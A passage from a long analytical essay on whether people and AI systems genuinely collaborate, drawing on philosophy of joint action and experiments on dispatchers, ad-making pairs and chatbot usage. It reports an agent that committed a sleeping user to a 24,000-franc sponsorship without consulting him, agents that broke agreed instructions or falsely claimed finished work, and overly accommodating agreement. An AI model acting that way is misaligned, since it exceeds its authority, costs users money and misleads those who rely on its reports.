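The last case is the dispatcher who signs without reading. Like the standby pilot, this dispatcher does not know how the work is going, but unlike the pilot, is not ready to step in. The signature may still settle whom the airline blames for a bad route, and a plan without it may be illegal. But if the dispatcher would have signed any plan, nothing about the routes depends on the dispatcher, and premise 1 is enough to show that the two did not plan them together.

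A dispatcher who reads all forty routes and finds nothing to change falls between the client who went abroad and the one who looked at sketches. The reading passes the same test as Tuesday's check, so it counts as a contribution. Whether it amounts to collaboration depends on what would have happened if the dispatcher had objected to a route. If the program would have replanned the route and offered an alternative, the two were ready to work on it together but had no occasion to. If the dispatcher could only accept or reject the whole plan, the reading was an inspection, like that of a factory inspector who can stop a bad batch from leaving but doesn't help to make the goods. How far people keep up such reading when the plan is nearly always sound is a question for experiments.

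### Acting through someone else

Some group actions seem to refute the first premise. When a company's spokesperson announces a merger, the company has announced it, although only one person spoke. In his 2014 article *Proxy Agency in Collective Action*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig calls this proxy agency, in which what one person does counts as something another person or a group does. It looks like a counterexample to the view he favours, that a group does something only if all its members contribute.

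Ludwig replies that the members do contribute, through the arrangement that gives the spokesperson her role. Being a spokesperson is a status, like being a banknote, that exists only because people go along with the rules that define it. Her words count as the group's announcement because the members accept them as such, so when she speaks, she expresses the agency of all of them, including those who are asleep.

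If Ludwig is right, premise 1 still holds but requires much less than it seemed to, because a party could contribute just by authorising someone else to act. A defender of version C might then say that the dispatcher plans the flights through the program, just as the company speaks through its spokesperson.

This defence applies the idea too broadly. One person can make an announcement on another's behalf, because announcing consists largely in saying words that count as official. Many joint activities are different. If Michael authorises Clark to play both parts of their piano duet, and Clark does so, the two have not played a duet. A deputy with the right authority could sign a plan for the dispatcher, much as one could make an announcement, but working out a route around a storm is more like playing the duet. Authorising the program may make the dispatcher answerable for the plan, but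 it does not make the dispatcher one of the planners.

Proxy agency also describes the wrong relation. It explains how the members of a group act together through a proxy, but it does not make the group and the proxy partners in the announcement. If the program's planning counted as the dispatcher's planning, the dispatcher and the program would count as a single planner in version C.

Delegation is a better description. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone analysed it in *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998). On their account, one agent delegates to another when it needs or wants the other to do something and includes that action in its own plan. They distinguish three strengths of delegation, which the convoy of Alice and Bob can illustrate. In weak delegation, Bob follows Alice's car without her knowledge, taking advantage of her going his way. In mild delegation,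 he prompts the behaviour he needs, for example by flashing his lights so that she slows down, but they have no agreement. In strict delegation, she agrees to lead him home.

The division of taskwork is the same in each case, because Alice does all the navigating. The cases differ in whether she knows about Bob's plan and has taken on a part in it. The strict case is the only one in which she owes him a warning before she drives off in another direction.

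Castelfranchi and Falcone also ask how much the delegator leaves open. Bob might tell Alice exactly which streets to take, or ask her to get him home and let her choose the route. The more he leaves to her judgement, the more it matters what kind of help she gives. She may do literally what he asked, or she may do more, for instance by waiting until he has found his keys. She may also give what Castelfranchi and Falcone call critical help, which means changing the request to serve its purpose. For example, if Bob asks her to take the motorway and she knows it is closed, she takes him another way.

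If a human junior takes the program's place, version C is delegation in the strict and open sense. The senior dispatcher asks for forty routes and leaves the choices to the junior. This can be sensible. It can also become collaboration while the junior still draws all the routes, if the junior comes back at noon to say that the northern airports look tight and asks whether delays would be better than diversions. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat delegation and its counterpart, adopting another's goal, as basic ingredients of collaboration, which leaves room for cases that have these ingredients but are not collaboration. If the junior returns only with the finished plan and the senior only signs it, the senior has relied on the junior's work without joining in it.

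### Technicians who gathered data for a machine

In version C the machine does the task and a person approves it. Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods studied roughly the reverse in *Human interaction with an "intelligent" machine* (1987). Technicians had to find faults in electromechanical equipment with the aid of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The program did the diagnosing. It specified what to observe or measure, the technician reported the result, and the program selected the next check until it could name the fault.

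The designers had given the technician the role of a passive gatherer of data, and the program did all the reasoning. The technician still did part of the work by handling the equipment. There was also hard interdependence in both directions, because the program could not go on without a reading, and a technician who followed the intended procedure did not know what to measure until the program specified it.

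Roth, Bennett and Woods found this arrangement inadequate because diagnosis did not follow the path the designers had expected. Instructions left out details that the technician had to supply. Some equipment was in an unusual condition, and some situations were beyond what the program could handle. After a mistaken entry or a misread instruction, the technician had to notice that the questions no longer made sense and get the diagnosis back on course. This work required knowledge and active participation from the technicians, although it was not officially part of their job.

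The technicians differed in how they dealt with this. Passive ones followed the program's instructions and could go a long way in the wrong direction. Active ones formed their own ideas about the fault, judged whether a request was sensible and redirected the program when it went wrong, and they did better. Their better results may be partly due to skill, because a technician who understands the equipment well will find it easier both to take an active part and to locate the fault. The study also covered only one early expert system, and a program with more knowledge would have needed correcting less often.

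Even so, the study provides some evidence that Woods's sentence is a law about how systems behave and not just a rule about how to use a word. The design left all the reasoning to the machine, and it worked well only when the technicians departed from it. Roth, Bennett and Woods concluded that designers should build programs to help people solve their problems, and that the person should manage the program as one source of knowledge among others.

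The technicians at least had chances to step in, since the program stopped at every step with a request, and a strange request was a sign that it had gone wrong. The dispatcher in version C gets no such signs during planning, because the program makes no requests until it has finished all forty routes, and then it needs only a signature.

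## Whether a machine can be a party to collaboration

On almost every account, Ines and Paul are collaborating in version B, where they settle each route through proposals and objections. When the program replaces Paul, the work may go on exactly as before, yet one can still hold that Ines is only using a very good instrument.

Back-and-forth between a person and a machine can't settle whether the machine is a collaborator, because people also go back and forth with things that are plainly not partners. *Material for Thought* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) compares writing with generative AI to working with clay. A potter presses the clay, feels how it gives, and presses differently. The potter and the clay each affect what the other does, so they are interdependent by any test that counts only influence, but nobody thinks the clay helped.

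### Supervising a car

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that people act together with the machines they supervise. Köhler (2020) sets out and rejects this argument in *Instrumental Robots*. In one of Nyholm's cases, a person rides in a self-driving car, watches the road and would take over if necessary. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work while the adult supervises. In his view, they rob the bank together, although only the adult is responsible, and the passenger and the car drive together in the same way.

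Köhler concedes that such cars are agents. He relies on the functionalist view that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of what it does in the system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a program that plays Go has a simple kind of agency because it has states that track the board, a state that aims at winning, and the capacity to make moves that bring the board closer to a win.

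Köhler denies that the passenger and the car share an intention. The passenger may intend to *use* the car to get home, while the car, so far as it intends anything, intends to reach the address. Neither has to intend that they drive there together, and the car does its job just as well without such an intention. Giving the passenger authority over the car doesn't make the drive a joint action, because Shapiro's account of joint action under authority also requires a shared intention. Köhler therefore groups the car with police dogs and plough cattle, which are limited agents that people use.

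This works against Nyholm, since one case of supervision without a shared intention shows that supervision does not guarantee collaboration. It is less effective against version B. The passenger wants a service that requires no contribution from them, whereas the dispatcher wants routes that both dispatcher and program have worked on. An engineer could build that aim into the program. It would treat a route as unfinished until the dispatcher had dealt with it, and if the dispatcher stopped replying, it would send the dispatcher a question instead of filing its own choice. On the functionalist view, such a state looks much like an intention that *they* settle the route. Köhler expects most systems to lack such intentions because most jobs don't need them, which is a prediction about what people will build.

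Two of the philosophical accounts exclude machines whatever their design. Searle treats "we" intentions as a biological phenomenon. Köhler points out that if we drop the biology, only a basic kind of intention that can't be analysed further remains, so we have no way to test a program for it. Gilbert's account requires obligations, which Köhler thinks only moral agents can have.

### Parties of similar status

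Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the word "collaboration". They hold that it assumes the parties have, or act as if they have, similar status, meaning comparable capacity for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. In their view, a commercial product does not have similar status to a human. They call its condition heteronomy, meaning rule by someone else, because a human always chooses its ends, though it may have considerable freedom in how it reaches them.

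That human need not be the person using the program. Evans and colleagues expect that employers will own and operate most people's AI "co-workers", and they describe AI at work as mainly an extension of capital. In the dispatcher's office, the airline might have set how much fuel the program should treat an hour's delay as worth. The dispatcher can object to any route, but every alternative the program offers will reflect that figure, which the program cannot reconsider. Paul also works to the airline's priorities, but he can think they are wrong tonight and tell Ines so.

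Similar status is too strong a requirement if it means equal abilities or equal responsibility. A parent and a five-year-old can bake a cake together, although the child has less of both. The objection from heteronomy, that a machine's goals are always set from outside, is stronger, because the child does have wishes of its own, such as a preference for chocolate. But this objection depends heavily on the word "always". Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also observe that people mostly set the goals of present systems and leave them only the sub-goals and plans. They deny that this limit is part of the concept of agency, because agents in nature also revise their final goals. If they are right, heteronomy is a feature of current products, and a different product might not have it. It is also unclear why a collaborator must choose the final end, since Paul didn't decide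 that the airline should fly forty flights.

The phrase "or behave as if they are" also weakens the case, since a program that behaved like a peer throughout version B would satisfy that condition. Evans and colleagues would hardly welcome that result, because they want a sharp line between real and "faux" peers to protect human dignity and transparency. But dignity and transparency are reasons not to mislead workers about the program, and they would be reasons even if status had nothing to do with collaboration.

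Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass raised a more practical doubt in 2007 when they compared robots with the good teammates described in research on human teams. They argued that robots without humanlike mental models or a sense of self may prove untrustworthy, leading people to reject them from their teams. Nass had been more hopeful about computers in 1996, when he and his colleagues predicted that people would treat a computer as a teammate if they shared an identity with it and depended on it for the result.

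Later evidence counts against the prediction of distrust where the machine is competent, but gives more support to the doubt about full acceptance. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (2026) reports that when artificial agents match human performance, people's behaviour shows about as much trust in them as in human partners, and people do the task about as well. However, people attribute less responsibility to the agents. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026) reports that people often find working with AI less meaningful than working with a person, and tend to see it as a subordinate. Acceptance is still weak evidence of whether a machine can be a collaborator, since people could welcome a tool as a colleague or refuse to recognise a real one.

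### What the word hides

In *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, Sarkar (2023) objects that calling an AI system a collaborator gives it the credit for what its data labellers know. This objection would stand even if machines could meet every condition of joint action. To collaborate is, at root, to labour together, and Sarkar asks whose labour the machine's share contains. Ordinary software involves a toolmaker and a tool user, as a chisel involves a blacksmith and a sculptor. Most AI systems add a third party, the people who label examples for the system to learn from. Sarkar cites *Time* magazine's finding that Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling used in ChatGPT's filters for toxic text. Other labellers are radiologists, farmers and drivers, who annotate data for systems meant to automate part of their own work.

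He therefore recommends the word "tool". Nobody speaks of a collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer, or a pianist and a piano.

The facts about pay and credit are serious, but they don't rule out the machine as a collaborator. Paul learned to plan flights from older dispatchers whom nobody thanks, and he can still plan them with Ines. Nor does the argument apply to every machine. Sarkar acknowledges that some systems learn from simulations or by playing against themselves. If the planning program worked from equations for wind and fuel, it might not depend on data labellers at all, and we could still ask whether it was a party to the work.

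Calling the system a "tool" is probably no fairer to the labellers than calling it a partner. As Sarkar describes it, the tool model includes a maker and a user but leaves out the labellers. A company could call its product a tool and still pay them two dollars an hour. Sarkar's better proposal is that anyone who calls the system a partner should acknowledge the people whose skill it reproduces.

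Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on interfaces, prefers what he calls supertools, powerful devices that leave people in control. He thinks that designing for teammates tempts engineers to imitate people. The disagreement between advocates of tools and advocates of teammates is smaller than it sounds, because a designer could make the planning program observable and directable and call it either one. The real difference is over initiative. If the program flags the gate shortage before the dispatcher has thought of it, an advocate of teammates will see a success, while an advocate of tools will want to know who can switch that behaviour off.

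### Teammates by definition

Researchers on human-autonomy teaming, who study people working with highly automated partners, define a teammate by what it does. O'Neill and colleagues (2022) and the US National Academies (2021) look for a role in the team, interdependence with the other members, and some self-direction. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023) describes O'Neill and colleagues' concept as central to the field. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021) lists five essential elements, beginning with a high level of agency and the ability to communicate. It also treats interdependence as a core part of teamwork, and its extreme example is a person and a robot who have to synchronise their movements to push a box together.

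In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) restrict their definition to agents that can do most of these things: plan in several steps, explain themselves, sustain an interaction, reflect on their work to improve it, and function autonomously. Such agents and people form a team when they pursue shared goals and coordinate their actions as they go.

These definitions give sensible results in the dispatcher's cases. The program in version A has a role and plenty of self-direction but no interdependence, so it isn't a teammate. In version B, it can be one. Unlike Searle's account, the definitions also give engineers something to build.

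The case for counting a program as a collaborator is weakest on the shared goal. A program pursuing a target that somebody typed in has the same target as the dispatcher, but a guided missile also has the same target as the officer who fired it, so having the same target isn't enough. To share the goal, the program would at least have to keep working towards it when the original plan no longer serves it, as Paul would if he noticed that Ines's route was about to miss the last open gate. Some definitions, however, are too strict. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration and adds social bonding to the definition, but two colleagues who strongly dislike each other may still collaborate very well.

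Lou and colleagues also admit that an AI agent, unlike a human teammate, cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions or actions. Defining team members by role does not make an agent answerable for the job it is assigned.

### Whether following the rules is enough

In 1997 the computer scientist Milind Tambe published STEAM, a set of general teamwork rules for software agents that drew on Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint commitment. He tested it on teams that included simulated helicopter pilots. If one pilot agent detects that the target is already destroyed, it must inform the rest of the team before turning back. Agents using STEAM also weigh the burden of sending a message against the chance that their teammates lack the information, and send nothing when the message isn't worth that burden.

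Agents that follow these rules do what a joint persistent goal requires. Whether they *have* such a goal depends on whether their internal states are beliefs and wants, and a functionalist will say they are. Cohen and Levesque wrote their definition with software in mind, so it would be odd to object that software satisfies it.

Suppose that the planning program follows rules like STEAM's and fails to report that an airport has closed. The dispatcher can log a fault, rely on the program less in future, or shout at it. None of these is a rebuke in Gilbert's sense, because a rebuke is addressed to someone who owed a warning and can see that they owed it.

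Now suppose the vendor deletes the rule overnight because the messages cost too much. If a manager told Paul to stop warning Ines, he would owe her at least a word about it. The program has no such obligation. The dispatcher does have a fair grievance, but against the vendor or the airline that agreed to the change.

Philosophers disagree about whether people must be able to owe each other something in order to collaborate, and much of the argument over machines repeats that older one. If Bratman is right that people can act together without obligations, machines should not need to be capable of obligation either. If Gilbert is right, the requirement applies to both. Bratman's view seems better for the narrower question of whether the dispatcher and the program worked out tonight's route together, because an obligation that never had to be invoked made no difference to the route. Obligation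 is harder to leave out of the Basic Compact, because the program's rules can change overnight and the dispatcher needs to know who must give notice.

Rules can also fail in a way that Tambe's agents, with their fixed repertoire, rarely faced. A promise is defective when the speaker can't perform it, and *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this point to agents built on language models, whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. A planning agent might assure the dispatcher that it will watch the storm overnight and send a warning, although nothing will run after the dispatcher closes the window. The paper distinguishes an older idea of commitment, an agent's persistence in its own intentions, from a later one, a relation between agents. An agent could persist in its intentions throughout a session and still make the dispatcher a promise it can't keep.

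*Empty Commitments* also cites studies from 2026 in which agents agreed to instructions about how to work and then broke them, or claimed to have finished work they had not done. Because of such false reports, the dispatcher would have to keep checking on the agents, and a joint persistent goal is meant to make that checking unnecessary.

### What language-model agents are reported to do

Philosophers have not settled whether AI systems can act jointly with people. *Artificial Joint Intentionality*, a Synthese call for papers that closed in July 2026, invited work on AI systems that might qualify as partners in social agency.

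Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, gives a fairly definite answer. The paper concerns legal liability, and it uses Bratman's theory to find where a person and an agent stop following the same plan. Yao restates shared cooperative activity as five conditions and compares them with what AI agents do:

| Condition, in Yao's version | What Yao reports of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Each intends that they do the activity together | Absent |
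| Each one's plan relies on the other's part | Imitated, by breaking the user's goal into steps |
| Each adjusts to the other | Imitated, by changing the output after feedback |
| Each persists as long as the other does | Imitated, by keeping the context over many turns |
| All this is common knowledge | Absent |

Yao calls the result a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Users mistake it for real shared activity, so they trust the agent more and check it less.

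Yao discusses a case from a March 2026 *New York Times* report, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which Heyneman could not pay. The agent adjusted to everyone it dealt with and persisted all night. But its plan did not mesh with Heyneman's, and he had no chance to find that out because the agent never consulted him about the payment.

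The case is good evidence that an agent can be responsive and persistent yet lack something important. It is weaker evidence that the missing thing is an intention no machine could have, because an overeager human assistant might have made the same deal. For the two absences, Yao cites only one paper, published in 2004, long before agents of this kind existed. The list also omits Bratman's commitment to mutual support, on which present agents might do rather well. A program that asked about a mistyped airport code would at least be behaving as that condition requires.

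*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) shows how far coordination can go without any of the attitudes in dispute. Language-model agents needed a partner's intermediate result but had not been told that a partner existed. They had access to a store that their instructions described as a convenience for their own use. When an agent saw another agent's entry in a list, it went on to read an entry by another agent in 213 of 215 simulated worlds, and in 280 of 286 in a second implementation of the test. The agents succeeded jointly only through this store.

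Whether the agents wrote anything useful in the store depended partly on an ordinary workflow instruction, which nobody would read as an invitation to collaborate. Without that instruction, three-quarters of the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never wrote down their intermediate result after finding the store empty. The paper states that its measure does not establish any intention to coordinate.

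Two clerks on different shifts could be in the same position as the agents. Each finds a notebook in a drawer, takes it for their own, and copies useful figures from it. Each then finishes a calculation that neither could have finished alone. They have depended on each other and produced a joint result, but they have not worked together, because neither knows that the other exists. So a successful product from two agents, or from an agent and a person, does not show that they collaborated. There is a stronger case for calling the dispatcher's program a collaborator, because its instructions can include the fact that there is a dispatcher and what the dispatcher has objected to.

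Language models have another habit that matters for version B. Lou and colleagues warn that AI can be overly accommodating and give its users false confidence. Suppose the dispatcher moves a track south, then back north, and the program agrees both times. The program is responsive in a sense, because each reply depends on the dispatcher's last message, but it only repeats the dispatcher's own view. To contribute anything, it must sometimes hold to a proposal for a reason, such as the fuel it would take to fly around the storm, and give way when the dispatcher has a better reason.

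### Between tool and partner

Some writers treat collaboration as a matter of degree. Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust (2026), in *God, Servant, Master or Friend?*, describe a spectrum that researchers on creative software have long used, from support tool through co-creative collaborator to autonomous creative entity. They call the collaborator metaphor very fruitful, though they repeat Sarkar's worry that it can mislead. Chai and Railton treat agency itself as having several dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner scores low but not zero on most of these, and more sophisticated agents have further capacities, such as planning jointly and regulating themselves by norms.

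A program can meet some of the conditions for collaboration more fully than others do. It may take account of more of the dispatcher's objections, or offer more help. But a program with more agency does not necessarily collaborate more. In version C, the program could score highly on all seven dimensions and still plan every route without the dispatcher. The spectrum of creative software has the same problem, since it ends with a system that creates on its own and so no longer collaborates.

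A second compromise holds that the collaboration is between people and the machine is the means. Sarkar writes that human-AI collaboration is really "human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised". Calling the data labellers collaborators seems too generous, because they don't know that the dispatcher exists, and nothing either side does tonight will change what the other does. The dispatcher depends on them as a reader depends on the compilers of a dictionary.

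The idea fits the vendor's engineers better. In another of Nyholm's cases, a car's makers monitor its driving and keep updating it to match how they think it should perform. If the planning program's engineers meet each month to read the routes the dispatcher rejected, change the program, and ask whether the new version is better, they and the dispatcher are working together on the program. They are still not planning tonight's flights together, because the engineers take no part in tonight's planning.

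The most useful compromise is to speak of functional collaboration, which doesn't require obligations. The dispatcher and the program collaborate in this sense if each adjusts to the other's reasons, the program keeps the joint task open until both have dealt with it, and each helps when the other makes a mistake. Hoc's definition of cooperation and the minimal account of joint action by Vesper and colleagues don't require obligations either. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* recommends that designers make sure each party monitors the other's actions, because two actions that are each acceptable alone can do harm in combination. The functional sense is worth having because advice like this is sound whether or not the machine can have obligations.

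Critics could reply that people who use the phrase at work tend to drop "functional" within a few weeks. Even Yao drops it, denying that agents take part in genuine shared activity but then calling the Davos case "AI-human collaboration". A dispatcher who thinks of the program as a colleague may expect it to remember a favour, or to speak up if the airline changes its priorities.

Andersson and Elmqvist treat generative AI as a medium rather than a partner. In their writing program, Loom, the author invents characters and a language model plays each of them. The author watches them talk, types in an event such as a power cut when the scene gets dull, and chooses which branch of the story to keep. The model supplies most of the words and much of the surprise, but Andersson and Elmqvist deliberately keep the relationship unequal so that the human remains the author.

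Comparing the program to a potter's clay works for a story, where the author decides what counts as good. It works less well for the dispatcher, because a storm's location doesn't depend on what the dispatcher wants, and the program may be right about it when the dispatcher is wrong. The dispatcher therefore has to consider whether the program is right, which a potter never has to do with clay.

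## What experiments and usage records show about sharing work and handing it over

If collaboration is more than a split of tasks, the difference might show in the quality of the work, the errors people catch, or how the work proceeds. Researchers have looked for such effects since the 1990s, first with small groups of experts and more recently in very large sets of records. Most measured the result, or how much of it each party produced. Fewer recorded whether the parties responded to each other, although most definitions of collaboration depend on that.

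### Who works first

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked thirty airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather with the help of a computer program, and compared three versions of it. In the first, the pilots sketched routes on a map and the program worked out the consequences. In the second, they could also set limits, such as how much turbulence to accept, and have the program search for a route within them. The third also proposed a route without being asked.

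The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow their reasoning as well as their choices. Pilots who saw the program's proposal early judged the situation and the alternatives differently. Some pilots accepted a poor proposal, but those who had to build their own routes were more likely to avoid it. The experiment shows that the order of work can affect a person's thinking even when that person always makes the final decision. It shows much less about joint activity because it mainly examined how the program influenced the pilots.

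Guerlain and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, tested a program that checks people's work as they do it. Hospital technologists identified antibodies in patients' blood that can make a transfusion dangerous. They did the analysis themselves on a screen, and the program flagged steps that looked wrong or incomplete. A comparison group used the same screen with the checking switched off. The technologists who had the checking made fewer wrong identifications, and it did not make them worse on a case that the program only partly covered.

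This comes closer to joint activity, since the program responded to what the technologist had just done and the technologist could reconsider. But the experiment compared having a critic with having none, so it doesn't show that a critic is better than a program that gives its answer first. Drawing that conclusion requires combining the two experiments, which involved different professions and programs.

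Recent work on the order of tasks gives the idea some support, though little of it comes from observing people. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) simulates two agents that make a series of yes-or-no decisions. The "human" agent gives more weight to recent results, and the "AI" agent weighs all results in its memory equally. When one agent works after the other, it inherits some of the first agent's decisions. The pair did best when the AI followed a human agent that had started well, because equal weighting preserves a good start. It also preserves a bad one, and in that case an agent that chose at random did better.

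Sen and Jakkaraju say the usual practice is the reverse, with the AI producing drafts or options and people selecting and refining them. Their result is a limited reason to question that practice. They acknowledge that some results follow closely from the rules they gave the agents, and that real AI systems do not update by equal weighting. The model also adds the two agents' scores, so it can't represent a benefit that arises only from their interaction. They also report a test in which a human expert chose the variables for a forecast of company takeovers. The expert did better when choosing before the machine than after a broad machine search, but Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped to run the test.

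The best order may also depend on the case. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises work by Dai and Singh on medical decisions. Dai and Singh recommend letting AI screen low-risk patients first, which avoids unnecessary treatment, and using it as a second opinion after a specialist for high-risk patients, which reduces missed diagnoses. They found it better not to use AI for some patients in between, where uncertainty is greatest. A hospital could follow this advice without any exchange between the doctor and the program, so the advice concerns when to use each rather than how they work together.

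### Better than whom?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Afroogh and colleagues report that the combinations scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on average (Hedges' g = −0.23). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.39 to −0.07.

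The combinations did usually beat people working alone. Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a doctor reads 70 of 100 scans correctly, a program reads 90 correctly, and the doctor using the program reads 82 correctly. The program has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have had more correct readings by using the program alone.

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of experiment:

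| Experiments | Combination compared with the better party alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Afroogh and colleagues also report gains for tasks in which people created something, but give no figure. The contrast in the last two rows is much clearer. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are worse than the AI may reject its correct answers and accept some of its mistakes.

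These results show whether combining people and AI improves performance, but not whether the two collaborated. A system could outperform both a doctor and a program by sending each scan to whichever reads that kind better, even though the two never worked on the same scan. The 2026 meta-analysis of responses to artificial agents found similar performance with human and artificial partners of equal ability, but this also does not establish whether they collaborated.

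### Pairs who made advertisements

Ju and Aral (2026) say in *Collaborating with AI Agents* that most earlier experiments gave people a chatbot or an adviser. They wanted to study an agent that could change the shared work itself. In October 2024 they randomly assigned people to work with either another person or an AI agent. The final sample had 976 people in human pairs and 1,258 with an AI partner. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report.

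The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the software prompted it every ten seconds to act or wait. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an advertisement. Nobody told the participants what kind of partner they had until the end, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

In an experiment by Ju and Aral, people paired with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per person than people paired with another person. Separate raters scored the text of the human-AI pairs' advertisements about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale, and the images slightly lower. The human-AI pairs' advertisements also resembled each other more. Ju and Aral then ran a sample of 2,000 advertisements on the social network X, where they were shown about 4.9 million times. The two groups' advertisements performed about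 equally well overall.

The productivity figure needs careful interpretation. Human pairs, with two workers each, still made more advertisements in total than a person with an AI. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, a step the AI pairs did not need. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment doesn't show whether the AI helped or a second person slowed things down.

Ju and Aral define delegation as the fraction of text work that the partner did, measured in characters. On average, people left 58% of the text to an AI partner, compared with 50% to a human partner. Ju and Aral describe this as 17% more delegation.

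But the figure for human pairs would be 50% however they worked, because it averages the partner's share over both members. If one member types everything, the typist's partner typed 0% of the text and the other member's partner typed 100%. Gary and Sam, the two boys at the physics simulation, would get the same average as a pair who took turns at every word. The comparison therefore shows that AI partners typed more than half of the text, but not that people hand over more to an AI than to each other.

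Character counts also don't reliably show who decided what to write. If a person dictated a headline for the agent to type, the measure would count that as delegation. In the AI pairs, the researchers attributed any sudden jump of more than ten characters to the agent, so text the human pasted in would presumably count as the agent's too.

The records of messages and edits bear more directly on joint activity. People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits than people with a human partner. More of their messages, proportionally, were about the task, and fewer were social or emotional. Some messages divided the work, with one partner taking the headline and the other the image. In one human pair, by contrast, the partners disagreed about whether to use blue or green, gave reasons, and decided to try both. Ju and Aral conclude that with AI partners, coordination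 "becomes more directive than mutual".

They also looked at the minutes around particular messages. When people praised the AI's work, its share of the text in those minutes was 6.6 percentage points higher, and it wrote about 27 more characters a minute. Praise between humans had no significant effect like this. This analysis connects one party's message to the other's work, which a total for the whole session cannot do. It is still unclear why the share rose. The agent may have responded to the praise, or the person may have decided to leave more to it.

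The link between communication and results is weaker than Ju and Aral's summary suggests. They write that task-oriented communication "produced higher productivity" in AI pairs, but they did not assign anyone to communicate in a particular way. Human pairs who sent only task messages made an estimated 4.19 fewer advertisements than human pairs who sent none. The estimate for AI pairs is 4.69 higher, a gain of only about half an advertisement. People who delegated more of the text to the AI got better marks for it, but they submitted fewer and less varied advertisements.

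### A quarter of a million conversations

In experiments of this kind, researchers decide in advance who works with what. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, examined what people do when nobody has set the task. Anthropic supplied summary data on 249,834 conversations with its chatbot on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions about them, which Anthropic's analysis tool answered using a language model.

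One question concerned human agency, defined as the degree of control and responsibility that users retain. The model classified 72% of the conversations as "human leads, AI assists". It put 18.2% into two categories in which the AI worked alone or with minimal human input. Equal partnership and complete human involvement together made up only about 10%.

These results are hard to interpret because the model's instructions defined "human leads" as a case in which the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A person can supply essential input without leading much, as when a patient describes a rash and then follows the chatbot's advice. A chatbot has to ask about the rash, but it can make presentation slides from a short prompt. The definition may therefore help to explain why only 4.9% of conversations seeking personal medical guidance fell into the two most automated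 categories, compared with 58.7% of those that produced slides.

The definition of equal partnership has a different problem. It mixes up how a person and an AI work together with whether doing so improves the result. The definition requires the two together to outperform either one alone, but a conversation contains no record of what either would have done alone.

Other results in the paper are harder to reconcile with the idea that people are in charge. In 41% of conversations, users asked for the whole output at once, and most requests were fairly vague. Shao and colleagues describe this as "autonomous delegation rather than step-by-step management". A person can delegate first and take control when the output arrives, and there is some evidence that users did this. They reworked what the AI gave them in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks and 60% of those about tasks with serious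 but limited consequences. In conversations about the highest-stakes tasks, the figure fell to 52%, and more users asked only for explanations.

The researchers use "friction" to mean anything that slows the user's progress, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. They found it in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of those cases both sides contributed, typically because the user gave too little detail and the AI then misread the request. Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. When they challenged the AI's reasoning, the outcome was productive 81.5% of the time.

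Repairing misunderstandings is one of the duties in the Basic Compact, so these figures are better evidence of working together than the agency scale is. However, the researchers asked how the user responded to trouble, but not whether the AI noticed it first, admitted a mistake or asked what the user meant. A tool that never repaired anything could produce similar data if its users were persistent.

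All the labels came from a language model, and the researchers could not check them against the original conversations. For each question, they had tested the model's instructions on ten conversations from a public collection and compared its labels with their own. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until the model got those examples right. Success on ten known cases is a weak test of how the instructions would do on 250,000 others. The data also leave out Anthropic's agents for coding and office work, where people may hand over much more.

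### A maze with two players

A low rate of human involvement may mean that a machine ignores its partner, or that the partner has nothing to add. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. A language model and a person each had a figure in a small maze, and they succeeded if either figure reached the target within ten turns. On each turn, the model could move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The researchers varied whose figure started two steps closer to the target.

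The researchers also tested how well each model could solve such mazes alone. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 27B and Command A+ solved nearly all of them, while Command R solved 22%. Four of the researchers then each played 120 games as the human partner.

The figures below show how often each model gave its first turn to the person. The last column is the average of the other three, since each condition had the same number of games.

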